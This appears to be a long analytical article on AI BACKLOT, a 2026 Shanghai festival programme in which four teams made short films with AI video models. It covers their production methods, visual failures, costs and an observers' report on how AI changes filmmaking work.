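A photograph shows a model what part of a place looked like, and a spoken account adds what someone remembers about it. Everything else in the new picture comes from what the model has learned from other images. The picture is therefore not evidence of how the alley once looked, which matters to Hou, who also makes documentaries. Her reaction suggests that the picture came close to capturing a feeling about the place. Shanghai Observer doesn't report how many earlier pictures had failed to move her.

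### AI as a collaborator

Wachholz concluded from the work that AI can be a creative partner, like a cinematographer or composer who brings something the director did not expect. He does not think it always has to be a tool under the filmmaker's complete control.

The comparison describes the director's side of the work quite well. A director often asks a composer for something sad, gets something she had not imagined, and keeps it because it is better than her own idea. Someone working with a video model can do the same, and accepting a good accident is a skill.

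It fits the model less well. A composer has usually read the script, can explain why the cello comes in late, and may argue when the director wants to cut it. A model's surprises come from random noise and from whatever the prompt left open. The model has no stake in the film, and asking it to explain a bad surprise won't help the director much. Hou and Wachholz still had to decide which surprises belonged in the film.

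Wang and Li mostly treated the same randomness as a fault, and used line drawings and fixed assets to suppress it. The two teams' attitudes follow largely from their films. The story suffers if the Jade Maiden's nose changes halfway through a scene, but an unexpected light at the far end of an alley may improve a film essay about memory.

According to an opinion article by Gong (2026) for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, Wachholz also told reporters that "film is film" and that nobody needs to distinguish films made by AI from others. This is a reasonable view of how audiences should judge a finished work. It is less helpful to a festival trying to learn how people make such films, or to a viewer who might mistake the alley for a photograph.

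### Why fragments are easier

A film without continuing characters avoids many of the requirements that a shot can fail to meet. A shot of the Jade Maiden needs the right face, costume, position, action and light. If a model gets each of these right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will be right in 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, of attempts. The team would need about six attempts on average. A shot in a film essay might need only the right mood and a coherent space. At the same rate, 49 percent of attempts would succeed, and the team would need about two on average. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard to meet, but each one a story adds still widens the gap.

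Viewers also have fewer chances to notice inconsistencies when the images show different places and objects. If a character appears in 20 shots, there are 190 pairs of shots in which someone might notice that her face has changed. Short fragments fit within a single clip, so the filmmakers rarely have to continue a scene from one clip to the next.

Hou and Wachholz simplified their work most by largely avoiding acting, since they had no one to follow from scene to scene. The characters in a drama have to react to one another and change in ways an audience believes, and realistic scenes with several people require the most computation and show the most faults. The observers concluded that the film essay is the form best suited to AI at present, according to The Paper. Their conclusion is consistent with these difficulties, although they observed only one film essay.

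A film essay's fragments can still contain errors, such as a door that opens the wrong way, and a model's tendency toward a default style may do more damage here than in a fairy tale. Given a vague prompt, a model will probably produce a typical hutong, which is a poor substitute for the one somebody remembers. The essay's success is also weak evidence of how well AI would handle drama, because the essay works partly by leaving out what drama needs.

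### What the records can settle

The line drawings are a good example of what a team's work log can preserve. A log with the screenshot, the blurred clip, the drawing and the new clip would let another filmmaker follow the repair and try it.

It would not show how much the drawing contributed, because Wang also generated a new still before making the next clip, and a clean still might have helped even without a drawing. To separate the effect of the drawing from that of the new still, someone would have to run the same scene with and without a drawing, several times each, using the same model and prompt. A production that has a month to finish has little reason to do this.

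Seeing the 25 versions of the Jade Maiden's shot in order could be more informative than knowing how many there were. They might improve steadily as the prompts got better, which would suggest a skill that others can learn. If they were instead 24 failures followed by a lucky result, that would mainly suggest buying more credits to allow more attempts.

It is unclear how much of this material outsiders can examine. On June 19 the observers published their report with project files from the productions. IT时代网 reported that they released some of the files, while China.com.cn reported that they released all of them. Even a complete set might not show who wrote the final script of "The Bureau of Wishes", since Wang and Li worked out much of it in conversation. The essay's files could contain the photograph, the prompt and the generated alley, but Hou would still have to explain why that picture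 affected her.

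## The two films that aimed at realism

Lightcone and Tri-Head tried to show realistic people acting together in one place, which "The Fragments That Survived" had avoided. Huang Lei and Wu Hankun of Lightcone made "I Can" (我能), a present-day story about ordinary people. Yu Xi and Li Zheyan of Tri-Head made a short film about Red Army soldiers in January 1935 in Guizhou, a mountainous province in southwestern China. The Paper gives the titles of the other three films but describes this one only by its subject.

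### Back to filming actors

Huang chose a realistic story without knowing how well the tools could handle human faces. He told Yicai that he and Wu ran into repeated problems as soon as they started. They decided to go back to part of the ordinary film process, filming actors performing the scenes and then using AI to redraw the footage, a technique called 转绘 in Chinese.

One common way to redraw footage is to add noise to the filmed frames until much of their surface detail is gone, then have a model remove the noise while following a description of the new look. Adding more noise lets the model change the face, clothes and lighting more freely, but loses more of the actor's performance. Another method extracts the actor's pose or outline from the footage and uses it to guide a new clip. None of the accounts identifies the method Lightcone used.

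With either method, the footage supplies timing that is very hard to describe in a prompt. In one scene of "I Can", a mother reacts to the news that her child is ill. An actor might hold her breath, look away and answer half a second late. A prompt can ask for "controlled distress", but the model then has to fill in those details.

Huang thought the change greatly improved the acting, and that complicated emotions at least no longer looked mechanical. He was judging his own film, but other filmmakers' experience supports his view. Li Xinxin, who made the animation "The Bureau of Wishes" without filming actors, told Cover News that describing a performance to a model was less accurate than transferring one from a real person. ACM SIGGRAPH's *Nine Awaken* describes a 20-minute AI-generated animation in which actors' performances drove the characters, so the method can also be useful outside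 realism.

It also caused new problems. Cover News reports that the picture lost resolution and the acting styles did not match, but does not explain the mismatch. One likely cause is cutting between a redrawn performance and a fully generated one. Viewers will probably notice if one person in a conversation hesitates as a real actor would and the other gives a stock reaction.

Wu told Cover News that AI quickly reached 70 points out of 100 but that getting from 70 to 90 was very hard. It could take many draws and frame-by-frame adjustment of the keyframes, which fix the main positions in a movement.

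### Recorded and generated sound

Huang and Wu used people for most of the sound. Actors recorded some lines and AI generated others, according to Shanghai Observer, but neither it nor the other accounts identify which characters or scenes had generated voices. The professional composer tried working with AI assistance.

The final mix was the only part of the sound that Huang described as entirely handmade. He told Yicai that a film has to be precise to a single frame, even in its sound, and that AI can't do this. At 24 frames a second, one frame lasts about 0.04 seconds. Ordinary editing software can place a sound that precisely, so the difficulty is getting a model to do it on request. Someone also has to know where the sound should go, and Huang relied on human intuition for that.

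The pair were less strict in the one-day challenge, where they made a film about two fish. Jiefang Daily reported that they tried out AI voices from a long list in an editing app. Viewers can compare a human character's voice with the voices they hear every day, but they have no such reference for a talking fish.

### The table and the beds

Huang's clearest example of a failure was a group scene set in 妈妈之家 ("Mothers' Home"), a room with a table and several beds. The table lay crosswise when an actor stood in front of it but lengthwise when the actor stood at its side. From one angle, three beds were visible where only two should have been. China.com.cn quotes Huang's description from the observers' report.

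The error with the table is harder to catch than the one with the beds, which anyone can spot by counting. A real table also looks different from the side, so an editor has to work out where the camera is supposed to be before deciding that the table has moved.

A film camera gets this right without any information about the room. If a corner of the table is a distance *Z* in front of the camera and a distance *X* to one side of the direction the camera is pointing, the corner appears in the picture at a distance from the center proportional to *X*/*Z*. When the crew moves the camera, *X* and *Z* change for every object at once, and the new picture is consistent with the old one because both show the same table.

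A video model has to do the reverse and infer a room from pictures. A picture preserves only the ratio *X*/*Z*, so a table one metre wide at a distance of two metres looks as wide as a two-metre table at four metres. A picture also doesn't show what is behind an actor. The model fills these gaps with patterns learned from a huge number of flat images, and it may fill them differently in the next shot. The observers call the results "anchorless images" (无锚影像) because they aren't based on a fixed three-dimensional space.

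Huang compared this with a film set, where every props person knows that a vase on the left of a table can't move to the right. Real crews sometimes make this mistake, and productions employ script supervisors to catch it, but crews don't accidentally change the number of beds in a room.

It is unclear whether the faulty shots came before or after the team began filming actors. Footage of actors in a furnished room could have established the table's position, but if the room was empty, the AI model still had to generate the furniture for each angle. A rough 3D model of the room, with a picture taken from each planned camera position, would have supplied the missing geometry, though no account mentions one.

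Huang also preferred words to reference pictures. He told the observers that a model might pick up details from a picture that he didn't want. Wang Ze had run into this problem when a model copied the blur in his screenshot. But it is hard to specify the positions of a table and several beds in words.

Huang partly blamed computing power, saying that realism needed vastly more of it than animation and that one high-quality realistic frame might occupy several large racks of machines for twenty hours. That figure sounds like conventional computer graphics, where software calculates how light travels around a scene. A typical video model does about the same amount of computation for a cartoon as for a crowded room if the clips are the same length and size. Realism probably takes more computing power mainly because more of the clips fail.

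### Researching a river in 1935

Tri-Head's film had to be historically accurate as well as physically believable. In January 1935 the Red Army was on the Long March, the Communist forces' retreat across much of China. The film includes a battle at a river crossing.

Yu told the observers that he might once have spent three months reading material for a project, but with AI he could finish a preliminary collection in less than a month, according to IT时代网. He could use a language model to quickly find a timeline of events or the appearance of a particular rifle. His estimate seems to describe his work in general, since Tri-Head had only about a month for the whole film. It also covers only the initial collection of material, not the work of checking its accuracy.

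Yu checked claims by tracing them to their sources, asking the model to verify where its information came from, and giving it reliable documents to compare with its answers. Asking the model is the weakest check, because a model that has invented a fact can also invent a reference for it. It helps only if someone then finds the source and reads it.

Yu also had to check the landscape, including whether the vegetation matched Guizhou in January 1935, according to The Paper. A model asked for a river in the province could easily produce green summer slopes, which are common in travel photographs. The team collected reference pictures of the plants and terrain along the Luowang River.

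Yu also asked how to work out how high the riverbank was in 1935, given that the water had since risen. A recent photograph can make the bank look too low. If the water is now 20 metres higher, for example, a bank that stands 10 metres above it today stood 30 metres above it in 1935. That mistake would misrepresent the battle, because the soldiers would have faced a much higher climb.

The stones on the shore had to be the right shape and type for the area, though few viewers would notice a wrong one. Yu consulted friends in Guizhou to confirm details.

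Correct research didn't guarantee a correct picture, because when filmmakers changed one part of an image, the model could get other details wrong, according to China.com.cn. Someone who corrected a rifle had to check the riverbank again. Yu and Li described their image work more as preparing assets than as generating pictures, because an error in an approved image of the river could carry over into every shot that used it.

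Language models were a safer source of ideas than of facts, because nobody has to check whether an idea is true. Li sometimes asked one for every possible course of action, however extreme or implausible. He told the observers that some suggestions were absurd but still gave him a direction to think in. Yu found that AI's ideas tended to be an average of existing material, which is a limitation when brainstorming.

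### The ten-minute shot

Yu and Li first planned to show the river battle in one unbroken shot of more than ten minutes, to make viewers feel they were there. That shot alone would have been twice the minimum length SIFF set for a whole film. The Paper treats such a shot as a routine test of a director's staging in live action, but this understates how hard it is, even in live action. The war film *1917*, for example, looks almost continuous, but its makers joined many separate takes.

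For Tri-Head, the model had to keep track of the hero's condition, the extras' positions, the terrain, the props and the order of events. It could not do all of this at once. In one version, a soldier took out a grenade, and it appeared in his hand but also stayed on his belt.

Soldiers often carry grenades on their belts and often hold them, so each half of this picture looks normal. The error is that the grenade is still on the belt after the soldier has taken it. A typical video model keeps no list of objects, so it has no entry to remove when the grenade leaves the belt.

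The length of the shot made such errors almost certain. He Jiashan, who leads marketing for MiniMax's image, video and sound models, told Jiemian that storytelling in long takes was one of the main weaknesses of most video models, along with sharpness and consistency between shots. A ten-minute shot would need 40 clips of 15 seconds and 39 invisible joins. At each join, every soldier and wave would have to continue from the same position at the same speed.

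Generating the whole shot at once would avoid the joins, but ten minutes of video could take 10,000 times as many comparisons between blocks as a six-second clip.

The model would also have to get everything right in one attempt. Suppose that half of all 15-second stretches are free of serious errors, independently of one another. The chance of 40 good ones in a row is 0.5⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. If the team can replace each stretch separately, it needs to generate about 80 stretches in all.

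Visible cuts make this kind of replacement practical because a new shot doesn't have to begin exactly where the last one stopped. Tri-Head gave up the single take and divided the battle into several fairly long shots, then used editing to restore some of the continuity. Cuts can also hide a troublesome action. For example, one shot might end as the soldier reaches for his belt, and the next might begin with the grenade already raised and the belt out of frame. The published accounts don't describe the team's cuts.

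The makers of another AI film about the Red Army had a similar problem that spring. *走近AI微电影《青春的远征》的创作背后*, a PLA Daily article by Zhang Xuhang (2026), who worked on the film, describes a scene in which a young soldier jumps from a cliff with a bundle of grenades. In the first versions, the grenades still had their caps on, although a soldier has to remove the cap to pull the cord that lights the fuse. When the team added the cord to the prompt, the model produced a burning cord several metres long, or an explosion the moment the soldier pulled it. After several revisions, the team replaced the close-up with a distant shot.

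Both teams dealt with an error involving an object by changing what the camera showed. This is sensible, and directors do the same when a stunt or a prop fails. But as a result, Tri-Head lost the unbroken time that was the reason for the shot, and Zhang's team lost a close view of the soldier at the moment of his sacrifice.

### Three faces underwater

The supervising panel found a different problem in one of Tri-Head's underwater scenes, where the three men's faces were so alike that viewers couldn't tell who was who. If one of them were in danger, the audience wouldn't know which. According to IT时代网, the panel treated the resemblance as a fault in the storytelling as well as in the picture.

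Video models tend to generate the same few typical faces, as the tests of other models had shown. An underwater scene makes the characters even harder to tell apart because they can't speak and the water hides details. If they were soldiers in the same uniform, their clothes would not have helped either.

The panel could also notice the problem more easily than the team, because Yu and Li knew which character they had asked for in each position and could recognize him even when he was hard to identify from the picture. The accounts do not record whether they corrected the faces before the premiere.

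### Faces, feet and weight

The observers found related faults in several teams' AI-generated acting. The models smoothed out wrinkles and redness around the eyes, leaving what The Paper calls "plastic faces". Close-ups of one person could be acceptable, but in wide shots of several people, their features and expressions kept changing.

The way many models compress video helps explain the difference. In the design described earlier, each block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original picture. A face 480 pixels high in a close-up is 30 blocks high, but a face 48 pixels high in a wide shot is only three, so the eyes and mouth share a few blocks. A slight tightening of the lips could easily disappear.

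Smoothing also has to do with what models learn. Wu told the observers that an algorithm has no experience of itching, pain, thirst or hunger and can offer only a statistical average, which is never wrong but has no charm. Generated acting does tend toward common reactions, though "average" isn't quite accurate, since a single result can be odd. At another festival event, the director Qiu Sheng said that AI knows a sad person should cry, while a filmmaker can ask whether the person might not cry at all.

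Bodies caused as much trouble as faces. Characters in "The Bureau of Wishes" had slid across the ground, and figures in the realistic films seemed to float. When a person walks, the foot on the ground stays still while the body passes over it. If the body moves forward 70 centimetres during a step but the movement of the leg accounts for only 50, the foot has to slide the other 20. Animators prevent this by fixing the foot to a point on the floor. A typical video model generates only the appearance of walking, without fixing the foot to any such point.

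Weight poses a similar problem. When a soldier jumps down from a bank, his knees bend as he lands and his pack moves a moment later. Without these effects he looks like a cutout, even if each frame is convincing. Yu Baimei, a director on the supervising panel, told a workshop that AI was still clearly weak at depicting gravity and the relation between props and actions, a description that fits both the floating figures and the grenade.

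The teams often switched models to get around their weaknesses. One model might produce delicate faces but fail when several people moved, while another handled movement but gave a coarse picture and exaggerated acting. Combining models could improve single shots but made the acting less continuous from one shot to the next.

### What each remedy could fix

Lightcone gave the model more information by supplying a real performance, while Tri-Head reduced what the model had to get right in each shot. Lightcone's approach is better suited to a drama about a mother, where the audience watches a face for small changes, and Tri-Head's to a battle, where viewers follow the action and are used to cuts.

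Filmed actors could also have helped Tri-Head. Three actors with different faces would have made the underwater scene easier to follow, if the redrawing kept those differences. Their feet would have touched real ground, and an actor who took a prop grenade from his belt would have left an empty space on the belt. But a river battle needs many performers or a way to multiply a few of them, and filming it would have brought back much of the expense that AI was supposed to avoid.

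Shorter shots and tighter framing could have helped Lightcone hide inconsistencies in the room, since viewers can't count beds that are out of frame. But a group scene depends on viewers knowing where people are in relation to one another, and they soon lose track if a film uses only close views.

The two directors also responded differently when a model did not produce what they wanted. Huang told Cover News that he would normally want absolute control over a film, but that here he had to accept AI as another creator with its own logic and let it offer more possibilities through more draws. This works when several results would be acceptable, as with the expression of someone in the background, but it works poorly when a table has to stand in one particular place. Yu and Li changed the plan for their battle instead of continuing to generate the long take, which at least gave them a sequence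 they could finish in a month.

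## Time and cost, including the one-day challenge

The four teams had a month to make the films they premiered on June 14. The next day they had about six hours to make another in front of an audience. Wang Ze and Li Xinxin of N.I. gave the most detailed figures on time and money, including a cost for each of their two films.

### Six hours on stage

The historian Yi Zhongtian set new themes for the "My Story" challenge, and the teams received them that day. In May, Xinmin Evening News reported that Feng Yu, who carries on the legacy of the artist Feng Zikai, would also supply material, but Jiefang Daily's account of the challenge mentions only Yi. Gong calls Yi one of the judges, while Jiefang Daily describes him as the person who set the themes and reports no scores or winner.

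Large screens at the four corners of the stage showed each team's work live, so visitors could watch one team adjusting pictures while another made music. At 2:30 p.m. the host cleared the stage for the final stretch, and at 4 p.m. he announced that 15 minutes were left. N.I. submitted first. As the deadline approached, visitors gathered around the last team still working and applauded.

CGTN's *Inside SIFF's AI Backlot* (2026) describes the task as making a one-minute film using only AI-generated content. The teams must have had more freedom, because N.I.'s film ran 103 seconds and Wang used photographs of real places, including Shanghai's Grand Theatre cinema. He processed many of the photographs first to get better results from the model.

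N.I.'s theme was a story about a film fan. In their film, a ticket stub reminds someone of a love of cinema that has lasted from youth to old age. The idea came from the festival's 2026 tickets, which were designed as puzzle pieces. The idea also suited a short deadline, since viewers expect a face to change over a lifetime. The pair tried a live-action look for the first time, and Li said the acting and the quality of the shots fell short of what she had imagined.

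### What the two films cost

Wang said the ticket film cost just over 1,000 yuan, or about $140. He told Jiemian that "The Bureau of Wishes", the pair's animation, used about 200,000 credits, which he converted to roughly 20,000 yuan.

| | Ticket film | "The Bureau of Wishes" |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 103 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Production time | About 6 hours | 1 month |
| Reported cost | Just over 1,000 yuan | About 20,000 yuan |
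| Cost per finished minute | About 600 yuan | About 2,900 yuan |
| Estimate for conventional production | At least 100,000 yuan | At least 6 months |

By these figures, the animation cost almost five times as much per minute as the ticket film. One likely reason is that the pair had a month to test styles, revise characters and replace shots they disliked.

In the challenge, the time limit restricted how much Wang and Li could spend. *一人公司、抽卡博弈与AI短剧新战场* (2026), an article in the magazine China Report, puts the wait for a high-definition, 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0, a popular video model, at 10 to 30 minutes, even in the fast queue. Generating these clips one at a time would produce 12 to 36 in six hours, and a 103-second film needs at least seven. Wang and Li may have run several at once or used a faster model, but they had little time to make as many as 25 versions of any clip.

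### The price of a credit

The reported costs are inconsistent. Visitors who opened N.I.'s workflow during the challenge were surprised to find an eight-second shot that had used more than 2,000 credits. Wang said this cost a few tens of yuan, according to Jiefang Daily. But the animation's figures imply a price of 0.1 yuan per credit, or about 200 yuan for the shot.

A search found no official price list for the credits the teams used, but market prices allow a partial check. *AI做电影，远比想象中难* (2026), an article by the media outlet 深响, prices the video model Kling 3.0 at 1.52 yuan a second and HappyHorse-1.0 at 1.63. It puts a 15-second clip from Seedance 2.5 at 39 yuan, or 2.6 yuan a second, though the article rounds this down to two. At these prices, one attempt at an eight-second shot costs 12 to 21 yuan.

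If the 2,000 credits covered a single attempt, tens of yuan is much more believable than 200, but 200 yuan is reasonable if they covered ten or more. Jiefang Daily doesn't report the number of attempts. Wang may also have used two platforms or payment plans with different credits, or one of the conversions may be wrong.

If 2,000 credits cost 50 yuan, the animation's 200,000 credits cost 5,000 yuan, or about 700 yuan a minute. That is close to the ticket film's 600 yuan a minute and would remove most of the fivefold difference between the two films.

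### What the figures leave out

Neither figure includes pay. Two people worked on the animation for up to a month. Paying each of them 10,000 yuan, a sum chosen only for illustration, would have doubled the cost from 20,000 to 40,000 yuan. The figures also leave out the computers, which Asus supplied, and the advice of the experienced directors on the supervising panel.

MiniMax provided the credits, so the 20,000 yuan is Wang's valuation of what the pair used, and a customer might pay a different price. MiniMax also stood to gain from a low figure. It is unclear whether the 200,000 credits include the style tests and rejected character designs, which someone starting a similar film would also have to pay for.

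The time saved is hard to convert into labor. Jiemian reports that an animation of this size would take at least half a year by conventional 3D methods, but gives neither a source for the estimate nor a crew size. Two people working for a month put in at most two person-months. Half a year could mean 18 person-months with a crew of three or 120 with a crew of twenty.

The saving is easier to see in music. Jiemian puts a composer's fee at several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan, so an expensive composer could have cost as much as all the credits. Wang saved that fee by using a model, but he also gave up what a composer might have added.

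### The 100,000-yuan comparison

Wang estimated that filming the ticket story conventionally would have cost at least 100,000 yuan, about a hundred times what N.I. spent. He counted equipment purchases, transport, lighting and actors' fees, and pointed out that the film included martial-arts fighting.

This estimate is probably too high for a fair comparison. A crew can rent a camera, or buy one and use it for many films, so charging the full price to 103 seconds of footage makes conventional filming look more expensive than it is. A director with little money would also choose a story without a sword fight. The two results would also differ in quality, since Wang said that AI could not yet fully match filmed footage.

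Even so, AI was very likely cheaper for this story. If the true cost of filming were only 20,000 yuan, it would still be almost twenty times the reported cost of the credits. Filming would probably also have needed more people, because a story that runs from youth to old age normally takes more than one actor or a lot of make-up.

Wang was more cautious about the animation, saying only that filming it in live action would take well over twice as much money and time. He gave no figure for making it as a conventional animation. Nobody made a conventional version of either film for comparison.

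Commercial producers of short dramas have a somewhat better basis for comparison, because they make similar products both ways. Zhang Shuai, founder of 剧漫星河, told China Report that a high-quality live-action short drama had cost two million yuan to make the year before, and that one could now be made with AI for 200,000 to 300,000. He estimated that production with AI took about a fifth as long. These are one businessman's estimates, but a saving of 85 to 90 percent is more plausible for a whole production than the 99 percent implied by Wang's figures.

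### Why control costs money

Zhang Chiyu, the director on the supervising panel, told Jiemian that AI certainly saves money for a director who will accept a range of results, but that for now it has no great cost advantage over the conventional process for one who wants to control every detail of the picture. In his own work he used AI mostly for early concept design, when a director has only a vague idea of what they want and benefits from seeing many possibilities.

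If each attempt at a shot costs *c* and has a probability *p* of satisfying the director, the average cost of the shot is *c*/*p*. At two yuan a second, an eight-second attempt costs 16 yuan. A director who accepts half of the attempts pays 32 yuan on average, while one who accepts one in 25 pays 400, though the results may look much the same to everyone else.

In conventional filming, the first take is expensive because the crew has to find the location, build the set, arrange the lights and rehearse the actors. Once they are ready, another take takes a few more minutes. With AI, the first attempt is very cheap, but the 25th costs as much as the first. AI's cost advantage therefore shrinks faster when a shot has to be precise, because it needs more attempts.

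Four hundred yuan is still far less than a day's pay for a film crew, so the cost of credits alone doesn't support Zhang's argument. Time matters more. If each version takes 10 to 30 minutes to generate, and the team has to see it before changing the prompt, 25 versions take about 4 to 12.5 hours. A few dozen shots like that would take the whole month.

Yin Xingliang, whose company 新片场 sells AI video tools, made a similar point in another article by 深响, *AI视频的胜负手，与价格无关* (2026). Yin said that people doing commercial jobs worth tens or hundreds of thousands of yuan mind the labor and time lost to repeated generation but aren't much bothered by the fees.

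If all 25 versions are as long as the finished shot, its shooting ratio is 25:1, compared with the conventional 5:1 to 15:1 cited by China.com.cn. But only certain key shots needed so many versions. If a tenth of the film needed 25 versions and the rest needed five, the average would be 7:1, which is within the conventional range.

The budget gives another rough estimate. At market prices of about 1.5 to 3.3 yuan a second (the higher figure is for the Seedance 2.0 fast queue), 20,000 yuan would buy generated video 14 to 31 times as long as the animation. If the credits were worth only 5,000 yuan, they would buy four to eight times its length. Some of the credits went on still images, so both ranges are upper limits, and MiniMax's prices may have been different. N.I. may have generated much more footage than a conventional film crew would shoot, or about the same amount.

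A high rejection rate also makes budgets unpredictable. If each attempt has a one-in-25 chance of success, about one shot in eight will still have no usable version after 50 attempts. A producer with a few such shots could easily spend twice what she planned. 深响 reports that makers of AI films can't estimate their budgets as accurately as conventional producers can, and that the search for perfect details can go on indefinitely.

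### Other AI shorts

Several other AI films have reported costs, and some cost much less than "The Bureau of Wishes". The closest in length is 汇龙奇潭, a film of just over seven minutes that the graphic designer Wu Xiyuan made in his evenings. According to 新民周刊, it took him about 20 days and 2,000 yuan, a tenth of the reported cost of N.I.'s animation. It won 100,000 yuan in a Shanghai competition for AI films.

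"Zombie Scavenger" (丧尸清道夫), a three-minute film released in May 2026, reportedly cost about 3,000 yuan in generation fees. Its maker, a wedding photographer who uses the name Mx-Shell, finished it in under ten days.

| Film | Length | Reported cost | Yuan per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 汇龙奇潭 | Just over 7 minutes | 2,000 yuan | Under 300 |
| N.I.'s ticket film | 103 seconds | Just over 1,000 yuan | About 600 |
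| "Zombie Scavenger" | 3 minutes | About 3,000 yuan | About 1,000 |
| "The Bureau of Wishes" | 7 minutes | About 20,000 yuan | About 2,900 |

The order of this table is a poor guide to efficiency because the films differ in style and quality, and prices changed quickly. The filmmaker Li Muyang told 深响 that the price of using video models had risen more than twentyfold. He recalled paying less than one yuan for a 15-second clip from OpenAI's Sora the year before. Wu's 2,000 yuan might have bought much less video by the time of AI BACKLOT. Wu and Mx-Shell also worked alone, and their costs include no wage for their time.

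A low reported cost can obscure how many people worked on a film. Media reports said 霍去病, a viral work about an ancient Chinese general, cost 3,000 yuan. 新民周刊 found that three people had worked on it for 48 hours over four days, with support from a team of nearly 20. They generated 1,700 images and kept 95. An executive at another company complained that clients then asked why he wanted several hundred thousand yuan for something that others could make for 3,000.

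Work for demanding clients costs far more. Kong Defei, the founder of an AI studio, told China Report that a high-quality film of just over 20 seconds costs 10,000 to 20,000 yuan in generation fees. That is roughly 30,000 to 60,000 yuan a minute, at least ten times the reported rate for "The Bureau of Wishes". Kong also said it is difficult to keep an advertised product exactly the same in every shot, which advertisers insist on but independent filmmakers can often avoid.

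The AI feature *Hell Grind*, which screened in Cannes in 2026, shows how many clips high standards can require in a longer film. Its makers generated 16,181 video clips for the first 22 minutes and used 253 shots, according to 深响. That is about 64 clips per shot, compared with 25 versions of N.I.'s hardest shot. If the clips averaged five seconds and cost two yuan a second, generating them would have cost about 160,000 yuan, or more than 7,000 yuan per minute of film, excluding labor.

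## What the university observers reported

The "Industry Observation Report on AI-Film Hybrid Creation" (《AI影像融合创制行业观察报告》), by observers from the Communication University of China, draws general conclusions about how AI changes the work of writers and directors. Its main conclusion, that people remain at the core of creation, appears in the headline of every detailed summary.

### Publication

According to the festival's PR Newswire release, the report debuted at the premiere on June 14. IT时代网 and China.com.cn give June 19 as the official publication date. The observers may have presented their findings at the premiere and published the full text five days later, though no account describes this. Either way, they worked fast, because the month of production had ended only around June 13.

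A search found neither the full report nor the project files that the observers were said to have released with it. Public information about the report comes mainly from Chinese summaries published in early July. The summaries from IT时代网 and China.com.cn are not independent of each other, since both are organized as ten observations and they share many sentences. IT时代网 also writes "we hope" when it describes the aims of AI BACKLOT, which suggests that the organizers supplied its text. The Paper arranges its article by profession and adds material of its own, for example on when to stop generating. All of the summaries are favorable and may leave out reservations in the full report.

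### How the observers worked

The observers appeared alongside the supervising panel at the launch on May 13, according to Xinmin Evening News. They followed the teams for the month, interviewed them and had access to the production records. This is a case study, a close look at a few examples to learn how something happens. The method suits questions such as how a director chooses between versions of a shot. If the observers had used a questionnaire, they would probably have missed how Wang Ze turned a blurred frame into a line drawing.

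The summaries omit how many interviews the observers held and how they drew their conclusions from the records. N.I. worked mostly online, so the observers must have relied partly on what Wang and Li Xinxin saved or told them about that team. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026), a study of ten people who use AI video tools, describes its method more explicitly. The researchers held interviews of about an hour, transcribed them and used open coding, which means labelling passages by topic and grouping the labels into themes.

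The observers had no comparison group, so any conclusion about what AI changed depends on the filmmakers' memories of earlier projects. The four teams could not serve as comparisons for one another because their films were too different.

The observers saw only productions with sponsored tools and credits, and they had some ties to the programme. The Lingang government names their school as its academic adviser, and the organizers planned for the observers to choose workshop topics with the panel and the teams.

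The observers had a closer tie to Li Xinxin, who was a student at their school. Her team received one of the two honours at the premiere and provided the main examples for several of the report's conclusions, including those on script revision and storyboards. These ties don't prove bias, but they would have made it harder for the observers to write that one of the teams had wasted its month.

### Earlier and more concentrated decisions

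Sun Bin, the school's deputy dean, told Jiefang Daily that AI had made some of the work faster but had not made creation simple. In Sun's view, it had concentrated many professional judgments earlier in the process.

The best evidence for this is how teams prepare visual assets. When a team approves a picture of a room, the team settles the furniture, light and colors together, before generating any video. In a conventional production, separate departments often make these decisions at different times.

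The observers found a related change in writing. A language model can turn a short summary into an outline, character biographies and complete scenes, so the writer doesn't have to start from nothing. The writer still has to decide which version of a character's motive an audience will believe. The Paper concludes that first drafts become less valuable and rewriting becomes more valuable.

The observers also argued that advice from experienced filmmakers matters more when generation is fast. A team can get caught up in responding to whatever the model produces and forget about the audience and the deadline. According to IT时代网, an adviser can help with four things:

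- the limits of what a film can show on a sensitive subject
- when a shot is good enough to deliver
- which parts of a story suit AI
- what viewers will understand without having seen the production.

Tri-Head's three look-alike faces, which the panel noticed, are an example of the last point. The observers also argued that a faulty generated shot, unlike a mediocre shot in an ordinary film, can convey something the filmmakers never meant. This contrast is too sharp, since a misplaced prop or a wrong expression can mislead the audience of a live-action film too. But a generated picture usually contains more details that nobody chose, so there are more chances for such accidents.

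Sun's word "earlier" also describes only some of what happened. Decisions about the look of a film came earlier, but at N.I. decisions about individual shots came later, during the edit. "More concentrated" describes both changes, because two people working in one continuous process made decisions that a larger production divides between departments and stages.

### Storyboards and the edit

The observers called N.I.'s method of working without drawings "de-storyboarding" (去分镜化), but they did not conclude that shot planning had disappeared. Wang and Li adjusted their shot plans continuously instead of fixing them before production, and they made many of the decisions at the editing desk. They sifted through many versions for one that worked, whereas a conventional director tries to secure one good take.

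The observers thought this freedom demanded more of the director. Wang and Li had no drawing to compare a clip with, so they had to remember what each shot was for. Otherwise they might have accepted an attractive clip that didn't help tell the story.

The observers expected future productions to use a mixed method, storyboarding key scenes and the layout of spaces and experimenting more freely elsewhere. This might have helped Lightcone with the room where the table kept turning. A floor plan would not have made the model follow it, but the team could have checked each shot against it.

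One pair making one animation is weak evidence that AI filmmaking in general is moving this way. The festival's press release lists storyboards among the materials on display, so at least one other team probably still used them.

### Prompts, scripts and pictures

The observers concluded that a prompt is not a new kind of script, a possibility some people in the industry had wondered about. Their reasons came mostly from Tri-Head. A prompt may describe what a soldier does, but it also covers the photographic style, his appearance, the light, the shape of the frame and the model's settings. A script doesn't normally cover the work of the art and camera departments.

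Yu Xi of Tri-Head also stressed that the writer settles the characters, relationships, plot and action in a script before anyone converts them into instructions for pictures and sound. The observers therefore called the prompt an "intermediate text" (中间文本). The distinction matters in practice because a team that changes models may have to rewrite its prompts but can keep its script.

Some toolmakers expect users to stop writing detailed prompts. In *10万人排队、一键出片，AI创作越简单，爆款为什么反而更难做了*, 华 (2026) interviewed Owen, a product manager at the AI video company OiiOii, who said that the "prompt magician" may gradually be disappearing. By this account, a user can describe plainly who does what, when and where. A language model then rewrites the description as something closer to a professional script, and the software adds camera movements and effects. Owen has a product to sell, but his prediction fits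 the observers' view of the prompt as a step between story and video, and it implies that a person may no longer need to write that step.

The observers were less convincing about the importance of written language. They proposed a "linguistic turn", a phrase usually applied to a twentieth-century movement in philosophy centered on language. They meant that precise, expressive writing is still the main link between people and models, even when the result is a picture. Much of the evidence came from Huang Lei of Lightcone, who preferred words to reference pictures and found that starting with a script worked best.

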